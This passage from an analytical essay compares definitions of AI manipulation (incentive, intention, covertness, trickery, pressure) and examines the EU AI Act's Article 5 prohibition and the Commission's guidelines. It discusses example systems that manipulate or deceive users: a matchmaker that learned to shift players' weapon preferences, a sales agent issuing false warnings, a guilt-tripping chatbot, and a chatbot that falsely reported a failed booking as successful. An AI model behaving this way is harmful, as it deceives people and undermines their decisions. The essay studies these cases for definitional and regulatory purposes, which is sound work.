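| Harm on balance | unclear | yes | yes | no | unclear | unclear |
| Bypassing reason | unclear | no | no | no | no | unclear |
| Trickery | no | yes | unclear | no | yes | unclear |
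| Pressure | no | no | no | no | unclear | yes |
| Ordinary judgment | disputed | yes | disputed | no | yes | yes |

The "no" for the mace match in the first row is based on the diagram under which the trained agent is optimal. It would be "yes" under a diagram that includes the training records.

A definition based on impact incentives counts every harmful case as manipulation, but it also counts the tutor. One based on intention excludes the tutor only if it also specifies what it is wrong to intend, and it then also excludes a system that misleads people because its training never took their beliefs into account. Covertness covers most of the hidden influence but misses open pressure. No single definition matches the ordinary judgments, but trickery and pressure together come closest, since one or the other clearly applies to each of the three manipulators and neither applies to the tutor.

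Combining definitions can help in this way only if meeting either one is enough. Requiring several at once makes the classification worse. If manipulation required both an instrumental control incentive and unnoticed influence, only the tutor among the six systems could still qualify. Carroll and colleagues avoid this result by calling a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. The matchmaker acts this way regardless of its diagram. But the recommender with the frozen model also shows exactly the posts that a deliberate manipulator would, so its behaviour in a single setting isn't enough to tell the two apart.

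Most of the cases in the table were included because they are difficult for the incentive-based definition, so they are not a fair sample of that definition's performance. It correctly classifies Holtman's original recommender, which additive intent misclassifies, and the chatbot that told users a failed booking had succeeded.

### What the incentive-based definition was for

A defender can also object that the table tests a claim nobody made. Carey and colleagues presented the concept in 2020 as an account of an agent's instrumental goals. A chess player has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen, and a pilot has an incentive to reach a safe altitude. The concept doesn't imply that such goals are bad. On this view, the tutor isn't a counterexample, because changing students' beliefs is one of its instrumental goals, and the designers can approve of it.

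The framework's developers also did not claim that a system without the incentive has no influence. Everitt and colleagues explicitly excluded side effects, and Farquhar and colleagues promised safety only for stable variables. Carey and colleagues accepted that a recommender's posts will affect opinions whatever its objective. They also anticipated the matchmaking problem, warning that the lack of an incentive means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy.

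The definition's greatest practical advantage is that designers can use it before they train anything. They need to know which variables influence which, but not how strongly, and they don't need access to the agent's internal workings. One diagram covers every capable agent a training method might produce. By contrast, definitions based on impact incentives require a baseline, those based on intention require a model of the agent's beliefs, those based on covertness require information about users, and those based on harm or trickery require judgments about what is good or true.

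A defender could add that instrumental goals deserve special attention because capable agents search for ways to achieve them. If changing people earns an agent reward, it finds better ways to change them as it improves. The agent doesn't search for ways to produce a side effect, which may grow or shrink as the agent gets better at something else.

This defence of the concept is strong, but critics can reply that it gives up the definition of manipulation. In his 2024 thesis, Carey still equates avoiding manipulation with having no instrumental control incentive. A company that reads this could remove the incentive and announce that its recommender doesn't manipulate anyone. If the concept covers only instrumental goals, the company needs a further argument to support that claim.

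Critics can also question how much designers learn from the diagram alone. Whether one variable acts as a proxy for another depends on the data, so designers have to check this separately, and the matchmaking game shows that the conclusion can depend entirely on the answer. The Q-learner shows that two reasonable diagrams of the same machine can lead to different conclusions. Carey himself says that nobody yet knows how often incentives exist when the diagram permits them.

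The argument about search also has a gap, because the relevant search may take place in a process that the agent's own diagram leaves out. The matchmaker's training did search for whatever raised spending, and it found a way to change how players rank weapons.

### Objective, effect and purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act contains a legal definition of prohibited manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) bars companies from selling or using AI systems that deploy subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must thereby lead someone to a decision she would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, published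 by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists these conditions as cumulative, so a system must meet all of them to be prohibited under this provision.

The wording combines several of the definitions above. "Subliminal" concerns covertness, "objective" and "effect" cover both sides of the dispute over intention, and harm is a separate condition. "Purposefully" is difficult to interpret because it seems to require the intention that "effect" makes unnecessary.

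Franklin and colleagues, commenting on the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, use Carroll and colleagues' work to interpret "purposefully". They would look for a system that earns reward by influencing people, aims at the outcome and acts covertly. They define aiming by behaviour, without assuming that the system reasons as a person does. They concede that people can know they are being manipulated, and that relying on covertness can therefore backfire.

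The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) define purposefully manipulative techniques more broadly, as those that "are designed or objectively aim to" influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. No human has to intend the manipulation, since a system may have learned it from its training data or because it raised the system's score in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues on learning manipulation from training data, and cite Ward and colleagues' definition of deception when discussing systems that learn to deceive because it improves their performance.

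The Commission exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. This exemption seems to cover the recommender with the frozen preference model, whose influence is a side effect, and a company might present the path-specific objective as one of its precautions. But if the posts led users into gambling and the company could have foreseen it, removing the incentive would probably not be enough.

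The guidelines treat the other cases differently from a purely incentive-based definition:

- The sales agent's false warning is a deceptive technique, even though its reward doesn't depend on what customers believe.
- The guilt trip could qualify although the user sees through it, because the prohibition also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist.
- The tutor helps students make informed decisions, so it falls outside the prohibition.

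Even so, a system can be legal under the Act and still manipulate people in the ordinary sense. The Act probably wouldn't prohibit the sales agent or the companion chatbot unless their influence was likely to cause significant harm. The Commission wants the prohibitions interpreted narrowly, since violations carry fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act's explanatory Recital 29 also states that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

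The Act's focus on behaviour leaves another gap. Franklin and colleagues point out that a system can distort someone's preferences long before she acts on them, and they proposed adding preferences to its text. Krook (2025) similarly argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that chatbots can worsen a user's mental health over months of conversations that each seem insignificant, and that the Act is unlikely to prevent this although it covers harm that accumulates. Telling users that they are talking to a machine may not help, because such labels can deepen their trust, according to evidence Krook cites.

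The prohibition took effect in February 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5.
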